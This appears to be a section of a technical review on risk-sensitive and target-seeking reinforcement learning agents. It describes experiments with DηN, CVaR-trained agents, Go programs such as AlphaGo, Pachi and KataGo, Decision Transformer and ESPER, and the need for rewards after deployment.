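The first experiments used a 4-by-4 grid where the agent starts in the top-left corner and moves one cell at a time. The agent gains 2 points each time it enters or stays in one corner, and loses 1 point each time it does so in another. It has to make its discounted return as close as possible to a requested value. The starting stock is the negative of the requested value, and f(x) = −|x|.

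Ávila Pires and colleagues trained the agent 30 times and tested each trained agent on 200 episodes for each of eight requested returns. When asked for 7, 3 and −4 points, the agents averaged 6.95, 3.00 and −3.96. The largest average error for any request was 0.15.

Some of this error was unavoidable because discounting makes many exact returns impossible to produce. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked each agent for returns it had just produced, which were therefore known to be possible. Every result was within about 0.03 of the requested return.

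In a second grid, the agent could only gain points, and the discount factor was ½. It again produced the requested returns, from 1 down to about 0.06, almost exactly. Each step of waiting halves the reward's value, so to an observer the agent would seem to time its arrival at the reward.

The results on both grids show that DηN can use its stock to decide when to stop collecting points. Because the grids are deterministic, the results don't show that it would respond to an unexpected gain or loss.

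### Accepting or avoiding a risky goal

The next grid had two goals. The bottom-left corner gave the agent 1 point and ended the episode. The top-right corner was worth 3, but the agent first had to cross a cell that took away 2 points half the time. Ávila Pires and colleagues tested the same trained agents at different levels of CVaR. When CVaR covered only a small fraction of episodes, the agents usually went to the safe corner. As the fraction grew, they went to the risky one more often.

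The risky corner's bad outcome is almost as good as the safe corner's outcome. With the discount factor of 0.997, the direct route to the risky corner yields either 2.98 or 0.99, for an average of about 1.99, and the safe corner also yields 0.99. An agent that cares only about the worst half of episodes should still choose the safe corner, but it gains only 0.006 points by doing so (0.9940 instead of 0.9880).

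Past luck can't influence which corner the agent chooses here, because the penalty comes one step before the risky goal, when the agent has already committed to that goal. The best next move is the same whether or not it lost the 2 points. The tests differ in the starting stock, which the experimenters set according to the CVaR level. The risky goal also has the higher mean, so choosing it isn't risk-seeking.

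Some episodes ended with a return of zero, which is never optimal. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute this to how the agent's starting stock is chosen. A search tries 256 values between −10 and 10 and picks the one with the best estimated CVaR. Because the estimates contain errors, the agent can start with a stock at which it predicts no shortfall from any action, so all actions tie and it moves at random. Meanwhile, discounting raises the amount it still needs, in present-day units, until it can no longer collect enough. The tiny difference between the two corners' worst outcomes probably makes the problem worse, since the search tries values about 0.08 apart.

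Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that a CVaR agent can become indifferent even without such errors, once it has enough stock. They prove that an agent whose utility is smooth and always increasing instead becomes nearly risk-neutral over a long episode. Discounting makes the remaining rewards so small compared with the total that utility is almost a straight line over the range they can affect.

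### The risk-seeking grid

The experiment with the optimistic CVaR does include mean-lowering gambles. The agent makes three moves, each either right or down. The grid looks like this, and the last cell of each row ends the episode:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1.5 or 0 | 1.5 or 0 | 1 | |
| Row 3 | 1.5 or 0 | 1 | | |
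| Row 4 | 1.5 or 0 | | | |

Each "1.5 or 0" gives either reward with equal probability, for a mean of 0.75. Going right twice and then making either move collects 3 points before discounting. Going down three times collects 2.25 on average but has a 1-in-8 chance of collecting 4.5.

When the objective was the average over the best 10% of episodes, or a smaller fraction, the agents reached the maximum about an eighth of the time, as they would by going down every time until they were unlucky. They gave up expected reward for a small chance of an exceptional result. At 25%, they no longer took the riskiest path. At nearly 100%, they should have averaged 2.99 but averaged only about 2.6, which Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute to errors in choosing the starting stock.

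An agent that always goes down should also get nothing in an eighth of its episodes, or 12.5%. DηN got nothing in only about 3% of its episodes when it was aiming for the best 1%. Its starting stock was then −4 or lower, so it needed more than 4 points to gain any utility. If the first move paid 0, it could collect at most 3 more points, so every action had a utility of zero and it moved at random. To finish with nothing, it had to draw a 0 on all three moves and choose down on both random ones, which has a probability of (1/2)^5, or about 3.1%.

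This is good evidence that DηN's behaviour depended on luck within the episode. To reach the maximum an eighth of the time, a policy based only on the state would have to go down every time it was in the first column, after bad luck as well as good, and it would then also get nothing an eighth of the time.

However, the agent didn't gamble more when it was behind. It always gambled while it kept winning, but only about half the time once the threshold was out of reach. That drop came from the rule for breaking ties. If ties went to the action with the higher expected reward, an agent that could no longer reach the threshold would take the certain points when they were available.

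### When errors look like caution

Another experiment shows how estimation errors can resemble an attitude to risk. The agent had to leave a grid as quickly as possible while keeping its return above a set limit, and it lost 50 units of utility for each point below the limit. It could leave in three steps by crossing cells that each deducted 2 points, or in five steps without losing any points.

The short route has a discounted return of about −5.98, so it is the best choice when the limit is −6. But DηN rarely took it, and episodes averaged 4.93 steps. When the limit was −7, which left more room for error, the average fell to 3.40 steps.

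Ávila Pires and colleagues suspected that the agent was slightly overestimating its shortfall and that the weight of 50 was magnifying the error, so they trained agents with a weight of 500. The larger weight should make little difference to an agent with accurate estimates, since the short route stays within both limits. But with a limit of −7, the average episode length rose from 3.40 to 5.97 steps.

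The agent with the larger weight looks more cautious, although the best policy is the same. So if an agent plays safe at one total and takes risks at another, the experimenter also has to check whether its estimates are equally accurate at both totals.

### Requested scores in Pong

Ávila Pires and colleagues also trained DηN on the Atari game Pong, in which the agent gains a point when it hits the ball past its opponent and loses one when it misses. As in the first grid, the agent had to produce a requested return, which sometimes meant losing on purpose.

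They shortened each game from half an hour to 25 seconds, or 375 actions. With a discount factor of 0.997, a point after 25 seconds changes the return by only 0.32, and a point after a minute changes it by 0.07. In a longer game, most of the agent's actions would hardly affect its objective.

The results are averages over 12 training runs:

| Requested return | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
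| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

Random starting stocks weren't enough to achieve this. Ávila Pires and colleagues think the random starts added little variety to the stocks that the agent saw later in each episode, because these games were much longer than the gridworld episodes.

Their solution, *stock editing*, changes the stocks in recorded games before the network learns from them. The ball and the opponent behave the same way whatever the agent's stock is, so a recording of the agent scoring a point also correctly shows what would have happened with any other stock.

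For example, if the agent had a stock of −2 when it scored, its next stock was (−2 + 1)/0.997 = −1.003. Changing the stock before the point to −5 makes the next one (−5 + 1)/0.997 = −4.012, while the images, action and reward stay the same. DηN learned from stretches of 19 steps, and for each stretch the researchers drew a new initial stock between −9 and 9 and recalculated the rest. They could not reproduce their results without changing the stocks this way.

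Editing can't add play that the agent never recorded. Ávila Pires and colleagues suspect that requests for 4 points failed because the agent had too little useful data about winning by that much. Losing by 4 is probably easier to learn, because the agent only has to miss the ball.

We can learn little from Pong about how agents respond to luck. The researchers switched off the random repetition of actions that the Atari benchmark normally includes, so that returns would be deterministic. The only randomness left in the tests came from the agent choosing 1% of its actions at random, so the different results came almost entirely from changing the starting stock.

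### More recent agents

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning Based on Convex Scoring Functions* (Han, Liu and Yu, 2025) comes closer to the full test because it examines how a trained agent's actions change with its accumulated gain. The agent trades a simulated asset whose price tends to return to 1. In each of five periods, it can buy or sell up to 2 units, and it pays a penalty for anything it still holds at the end. Its network receives the time, the price, its holdings, a threshold and its accumulated gain. The agent learns to minimize the average cost over the worst fifth of episodes, which is the same as maximizing CVaR at that level.

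Han and colleagues map the agent's trades for different combinations of price, holdings and gain. Even when the time and state are the same, the agent's trades can depend on its gain so far. For example, in the third period, with a price near 0.5 and 2 units in hand, the agent buys more if its gain is low and tends to keep what it has if its gain is high.

Buying at half the usual price is a favourable bet, though, because the price will probably rise. The agent becomes less cautious when it is behind, as the theory of CVaR predicts, but this doesn't show that it is risk-seeking. In the last period, it sells as much as it can at almost any price, probably to avoid the final penalty.

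In *Beyond CVaR*, Moghimi and Ku (2025) trained a similar agent, QR-SRM, to maximize weighted averages of CVaR at several levels. They showed how to calculate which fraction of outcomes the agent should consider partway through an episode. For a single CVaR, this fraction is roughly the probability that future reward will leave the total at or below the original cut-off.

In one example, the agent starts by considering the worst 40% of outcomes, and the cut-off is a total of 6. After one step it has 2 points and the discount factor is ½, so it needs 8 more points, valued as of that step. In one of the two possible next states, half of the outcomes are below 8, so the agent should consider the worst half. If it had 4 points in that state and the same cut-off, it would need only 4 more. Every outcome there exceeds 4, so the fraction would be zero and the agent should consider only the worst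 possible outcome. A larger total therefore calls for more caution. The calculation assumes an optimal policy, so it shows what a trained agent should do rather than what it does.

Tracking the running total seems to have helped in a simulated trading task. QR-SRM, which tracks it, averaged 0.27 over the worst half of episodes when trained to maximize that average. An earlier algorithm that also tracks its total averaged 0.28, and one that re-applies CVaR at every step averaged 0.14.

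The results were less clear in a game where the agent lands a spacecraft in the wind. QR-SRM averaged 4.1 over the worst half of episodes when it was trained to maximize that score, but 10.2 when it was trained to maximize its average over all episodes. Results also varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 or more. Moghimi and Ku suggest that training on CVaR alone can lead to poor policies because it ignores information from the best episodes. None of these scores measures how an agent's actions changed after good or bad luck.

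Moghimi and colleagues later extended DηN's approach to other forms of discounting. Their method improved on an earlier one in 39 of 50 Atari games, but the comparison tested how the agents handled time. In their investment task, the agent's wealth is part of the environment's state, and its reward is the satisfaction from goals such as a large purchase. They report how often it achieves each goal, so the effect of accumulated reward on risk-taking remains unknown there too.

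### A full test on the risk-seeking grid

None of these experiments shows a trained agent switching between a safe option and a gamble with a lower expected return solely because of the reward it has accumulated. DηN's risk-seeking grid could test this without changes to the environment.

Consider an agent that has moved down twice and has one move left. It can go right for a certain 1 point, or down for an even chance of 1.5. Depending on its luck, it has collected 0, 1.5 or 3 points. The best choice under the optimistic CVaR's utility depends on the threshold (ignoring discounting, which is slight here):

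| Accumulated reward z | Threshold of 2.8 | Threshold of 4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no difference | no difference |
| 1.5 | gamble | no difference |
| 3 | safe | gamble |

If the threshold is 2.8 points and the agent has 1.5, the certain point brings it only to 2.5, while the gamble brings it to 3 half the time. If the agent has 3 points, it is already above the threshold, so it should take the option with the higher mean, which is the certain point. An agent that has learned this objective should therefore gamble when it is behind, even though this lowers its mean reward, and play safe when it is ahead.

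The higher threshold resembles the published tests whose objective was the very best episodes, where only an agent with perfect luck has a reason to gamble. The lower threshold corresponds to a starting stock of −2.8, well within the range DηN was trained on.

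## Trained agents that must infer their running total

The agents in the last section receive their running total as an input. Many agents trained on nonlinear objectives do not, and some have no way to work it out. Others can infer it, for instance from a score that the environment displays.

### Policies that cannot see the total

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, trained a Tetris player to maximize its average score over the worst 5% of games. Their method repeats three steps:

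1. Play 1,000 games with the current policy.
2. Sort the games by score and find the cut-off for the worst 5%.
3. In each game below the cut-off, make the actions taken less likely, in proportion to how far the score fell short.

Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points. Waiting to clear several lines together earned more points per line, but it required leaving deep gaps in the stack, which could end the game early. The trained player avoided deep gaps more than one trained on average score. It scored lower on average but higher in its worst games.

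The policy took features of the board as input, but not the score. Tamar and colleagues acknowledged that the best policy for CVaR might need the accumulated reward, but an earlier method that tracked this reward did not scale to a game as large as Tetris. They found that the state-only policy still gave sensible results. It played more cautiously, but could not adjust its caution as its score changed.

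A Tetris board holds some information about the past. Each piece fills four cells and each cleared line removes ten, so a player that knew how many pieces it had placed could work out how many lines it had cleared by counting the filled cells. It still wouldn't know its score, because four lines earn 4 points if cleared one at a time and 16 if cleared together.

In the two-step problem from Wang and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1, then chooses between a certain 0.5 and a 3/4 chance of 1.5. If a state-only policy gambles with probability q, its average over the worst quarter of episodes is 0.5 − q/4 when q is at most 2/3, and q/2 when q is higher. Gradient ascent on this average therefore leads to always playing safe if q starts below 2/3, and to always gambling if it starts above. Both policies score 0.5, and no value of q can produce the best plan, which is to gamble only after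 a 0. When a gamble fails after a 0, the update also makes gambling less likely after a 1, because the policy receives the same input in both cases.

Newer methods often keep this limitation. Luo and Delage train state-only policies for simplicity, as do several of the methods they review. Some of those methods, including the capped reward described earlier, use the accumulated reward to calculate the training signal without giving it to the policy as an input. With a cap of 1.5 in the two-step problem, the gamble adds 1.125 points on average after a 0 and 0.375 after a 1, while the safe option adds 0.5 either way. A state-only policy can respond only to the gamble's overall average of 0.75, so it learns to gamble every time and again scores 0.5.

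An agent can also get a poor CVaR score for a reason unrelated to the hidden total. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a maze where the agent gains 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a maximum of 32. The short route passes through a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and an agent that meets the guard loses 32 points on average. To maximize its average score in the worst 5% of episodes, the agent should take the long route. But during training, the worst 5% are episodes in which the agent met the guard or never reached the goal. The algorithm learns only from these, so it never learns from episodes in which the agent took the long route to the goal.

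Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". Learning can stop if many episodes tie for the worst return, because none of them falls below the cut-off and the update is zero. They prove that if a quarter of episodes tie for the worst return, an algorithm that learns from the worst 5% of episodes in each batch of 400 has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of resuming learning within a million updates. To prevent this, they train on all episodes at first and gradually narrow to the worst ones, while sampling difficult conditions more often. Luo and Delage instead add a second objective, based on quantiles, so that the agent also learns from the good episodes.

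### Go programs and the final margin

A state-only policy can respond to past gains and losses if the state shows them. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. White receives extra points, called *komi*, to compensate for moving second.

Like the chess program described earlier, a Go program typically gets its only reward at the end of the game and maximizes the expected value of that reward. But if we count points on the board as the reward, the same program has a target objective, because its utility jumps when the final margin passes zero. The board position determines how far ahead or behind the program is, so it needs no extra input.

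Suppose a program rewarded only for winning is 10 points ahead. One move gives up 3 points and guarantees a win, while another gives up nothing on average but loses 1% of games. The program should choose the first move. It accepts a lower average score to avoid risk, although it is risk-neutral about its actual reward.

In 2017, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. According to the report quoted in Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*, AlphaGo was 10 to 15 points ahead early in the first game. It won by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, explained that programmers had designed AlphaGo to maximize its chances of winning rather than its margin.

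This habit also complicated comparisons between versions of AlphaGo. Okun reported from the match for the *American Go E-Journal* that the new version could give its predecessor a three-stone head start. Professional players suspected that such a handicap might mean less between programs than between people, because AlphaGo plays slowly when it starts with a lead and gives its opponent chances to catch up.

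### Desperate moves and noisy estimates

Older Go programs behaved more strangely when they were far ahead or behind. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and favours the moves that win most often. *MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011), a thesis on the program Pachi, reports that when far behind, such programs tended to play moves that the opponent could easily refute, whereas a strong human would play patiently and wait for mistakes. When far ahead, they carelessly entered sequences that could cost them the game.

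A target objective explains only part of this. A losing program should take risks, but it should pick the ones most likely to work. Baudiš argues that the search instead tends to pick whichever move its random simulations evaluate least accurately. Carelessness with a large lead doesn't fit the objective at all, since a program that only needs to win should protect its lead.

When the chance of winning is near 0% or 100%, good and bad moves lead to nearly the same chance of winning. Suppose a good move raises the odds of winning by a tenth, and the program runs 10,000 simulations per move. In an even game, the move raises the chance of winning by 2.4 percentage points, and the typical error in each estimate is 0.5 points. If the chance of winning is only 1%, the same move raises it by about 0.1 points, and the typical error is also about 0.1 points, so the program can easily miss the best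 move.

Baudiš's solution, *dynamic komi*, changes the komi in the program's calculations so that the game looks roughly even. In the most successful version, Pachi added one point to its own score in these calculations whenever its estimated winning chance fell below 45%, and subtracted one whenever it rose above 50%. It repeated this several times while choosing each move. The bonus never exceeded 30 points, and it fell to zero near the end of the game.

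In even games between two copies of Pachi, the copy with dynamic komi won 54% of the time when it had 3.6 minutes per game and 59% when it had 20 minutes. Dynamic komi helped more clearly in handicap games. If Pachi's original estimates had been exact and its opponent had played as the search assumed, replacing the real objective with an imaginary one could not have helped it win. The improvement suggests part of its odd play in lopsided games came from errors in those estimates or in that assumption.

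Changing the komi can also show whether the margin affects a program's choice of move, because the stones on the board stay the same. A website about a famously difficult Go problem includes such tests on several positions. Its earlier page, *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 and Go-Playing Programs (2009 - 2011)*, reports that programs played very secure moves when they were far ahead and increasingly irrational "desperation moves" when they were far behind. In one position described in *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2015), the program's estimated winning chance fell from 59% to 38% as the komi increased, and it began to consider desperation moves. At the highest komi, it rated eight different moves at 38% or 39%, so a small error could determine which one it played.

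This comes close to the test described for DηN, since only the margin varies, but it shows only that the margin affects the move. Finding out whether the program was risk-seeking in points would also require measuring whether its desperate moves lowered the expected margin.

### Go programs that also value points

Some later programs take the margin into account. In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to estimate the chance of winning at many komi values at once, so that a program could apply dynamic komi. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues trained players for a 9-by-9 board that could aim for high scores and recover from severe disadvantages against weak opponents.

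KataGo, the program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), has a utility of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, plus an S-shaped function of the final margin. With the weight used for most of its main training run, gaining one point on a full-size board is worth as much as raising the chance of winning by about 0.7 percentage points. Gaining 100 points is worth only about 18 percentage points, so KataGo gains little by playing for large but unlikely margins.

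Before each search, KataGo moves the centre of its S-shaped curve to its predicted final margin. Judged by the extra term alone, it is therefore indifferent to an even chance of gaining or losing 20 points, whether it is 30 points behind or 30 ahead. A fixed centre would encourage gambling from behind. If the curve were always centred on a tie, for example, a program 30 points behind would prefer that bet to staying where it was. Like risk measures that an agent re-applies at every step, KataGo's extra term ignores the reward already collected. The term for winning still depends on the margin, but it hardly changes when the result is almost certain, so KataGo then plays mainly for points.

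How well a program plays from behind also depends on how it models its opponent. If it assumes perfect replies, it will see no benefit in waiting for mistakes. In the forum discussion *KataGo new run* (2020), a participant explains that KataGo trained for handicap games by playing both sides and giving one of them less search. In a handicap game, the network receives a signal that White is the stronger side and predicts moves, scores and winning chances accordingly. A program that is behind therefore has some basis for predicting mistakes, much as a strong human player does.

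### Models that aim for a requested return

*Decision Transformer* trains a model to predict actions from recorded episodes. For each step, the model receives the state and the total reward that the agent went on to collect, and it learns which action the agent took. To use the model, someone specifies a total reward, and the model chooses actions as if it were going to collect that amount.

As rewards arrive, the system subtracts them from the request. If the request is G and the agent has collected z, the model now sees

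request = G − z.

With discounting, the system also divides the remainder by γ at each step, so the request equals the negative of the stock. The model can therefore respond to accumulated reward without receiving it as a direct input, even though its training uses no utility function.

Take the earlier problem with three steps and a target of 3 points. The steady action adds 1 point with probability 0.9, and the long shot adds 3 with probability 0.25. Suppose the recordings come from an agent that picked between them at random, and the model copies the matching episodes perfectly. With an initial request of 3, it would behave as follows:

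| Steps left | Accumulated reward z | Request | How often the model takes the long shot | Best choice for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 39% | steady |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 94% | long shot |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | steady |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% | long shot |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0% | steady |

The model gambles when it is behind and plays safe when it is on schedule, much like an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the target. After a bad start, the requested reward is still high and little time remains. The only recorded episodes that earned so much so quickly were those in which a risky action paid off, so the model copies that action.

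But it also takes the long shot 39% of the time on the first step, which lowers both its expected reward and its chance of reaching 3. The recordings that ended with exactly 3 points include many lucky long shots, and the model copies them along with the steady successes. When it has 3 points and two steps left, the request is 0, and the model takes the long shot 88% of the time because that was the most common way to earn nothing. With 1 point and one step left, the request is 2, but no recording shows 2 points earned in one step, so the model has nothing to copy.

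Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed in *You Can't Count on Luck* that such errors persist however much data the model has. In their simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. A third action also has a negative average. The recordings contain each action equally often.

Among the recorded episodes that match a requested return of 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble that returns 1 half the time. A model that copies these episodes averages −0.17, although it could earn 1 every time. It also doesn't maximize its chance of earning 1, since it succeeds only 5/6 of the time. The model's choices also depend on how often the recorded agent gambled. If the recordings contained nine of these gambles for every safe action, the model would gamble 82% of the time.

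Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way on unlimited data can meet a request every time only if the environment's odds are the same in the episodes that met the request as in all episodes. A request for a total return usually breaks this condition, because episodes with high returns had better luck than average.

Their solution, ESPER, gives the agent an expected return as its target instead. It sorts the recorded episodes into groups according to what the agent did, and trains the grouping to carry no information about luck. It then labels each episode with its group's average return. In the example above, ESPER would label the gamble −2.5 even in episodes where it returned 1, so a target of 1 would lead to the safe action.

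The next table gives each method's best average score, out of a maximum of 1. CQL estimates the value of each action instead of copying episodes.

| Task | Requested return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling example | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 (a puzzle game) | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These scores cover whole episodes, so they show that copying luck hurts performance but not whether the models gambled more after a bad start. ESPER should also weaken any such pattern. In the introduction's first target example, ESPER would label the safe action 1 and the gamble 0.75, whatever the agent had already collected. An agent asked for the highest available return would always choose the safe action, even when only the gamble could reach the target.

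A model can therefore seem to chase its losses because it copies episodes in which taking risks happened to work. Similarly, a language model that raises its bets after losing in a gambling task may be imitating human gamblers, so its behaviour does not by itself show that its objective is nonlinear in total reward.

### Rewards after deployment

An agent that maximizes expected total reward needs rewards only while it is learning. Once its policy is fixed, its designers can remove the equipment that measured the rewards. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that an agent that uses its accumulated reward to choose actions still needs rewards after deployment to keep its total up to date. The same is true of a model that works towards a requested return.

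In a video game, a simulator or online trading, the rewards usually remain available after training. They can be harder to supply for a physical robot. Vamplew and Foale mention robots that learn to fold clothes or handle fluids with the help of thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers. An ordinary robot can work without these instruments once it is trained, but a robot that needs its running total can't, and it will have trouble if one of them fails. A robot trained in simulation may have a similar problem if its rewards depended on variables that only the simulator could measure.

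An agent that loses access to its rewards can do worse than one that never used them. Suppose the agent in the three-step problem has learned the best policy for its target, but its counter is stuck at 0 after deployment. It plays steady once and then takes two long shots, because it appears to be behind. It reaches 3 points in 43.75% of episodes, compared with 79.5% with a working counter and 72.9% if it played steady every time.

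Vamplew and Foale explain the value of knowing the running total with an example. An agent collects two kinds of reward, and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. The first step gives it 4 of one kind or the other, with equal probability. At the second step, it chooses which kind to receive and gets 4 more. If it knows which kind it received first, it can choose the other and always finish with 4 of each, for a utility of 4. If it doesn't know, half the time it chooses the same kind again and finishes with 8 of one and none of the other, for a utility of 0. Its average utility is then 2, whether or not it chooses at random.

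One possible remedy is to train a *reward model*, which predicts the reward for each change of state, and to use its predictions once the real rewards are gone. But a reward model that predicts averages doesn't capture random variation in the actual rewards. In this example it would always predict 2 of each kind after the first step. The agent never saw those totals in training, so its response could be arbitrary, and no response could raise its average above 2.

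The same thing can happen with a single reward. In the example from the introduction, an agent that needs 3 points is equally likely to reach its last step with 2 points or 0. A reward model would output 1 in both cases. An agent that had learned what to do with 1 point would gamble every time and succeed in a quarter of episodes, instead of the half it would achieve by always playing safe.

An agent that won't see its rewards may do best with a different plan from its first action, before it has received any reward. In an extended version of their example, Vamplew and Foale add a second route that always ends with 3 of each kind of reward, for a utility of 3. The original route is worth 4 to an agent that will see its rewards but only 2 to one that won't, so only the agent that won't see them should take the new route.

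Vamplew and Foale recommend that designers who expect to lose access to the rewards after training also replace them with the reward model's predictions during training. This works in their example, but it can fail if the designer also calculates the utility from the predictions. Suppose the original route's second step always gives 2 of each kind of reward. The predicted totals are then 4 of each, for a utility of 4, but the real totals are 6 of one and 2 of the other, for a utility of 2. An agent trained entirely on predictions would choose this route over the one that guarantees 3. Because the real rewards are still available during training, the designer can avoid the error by giving the policy only the predicted totals and calculating the utility from the real ones.
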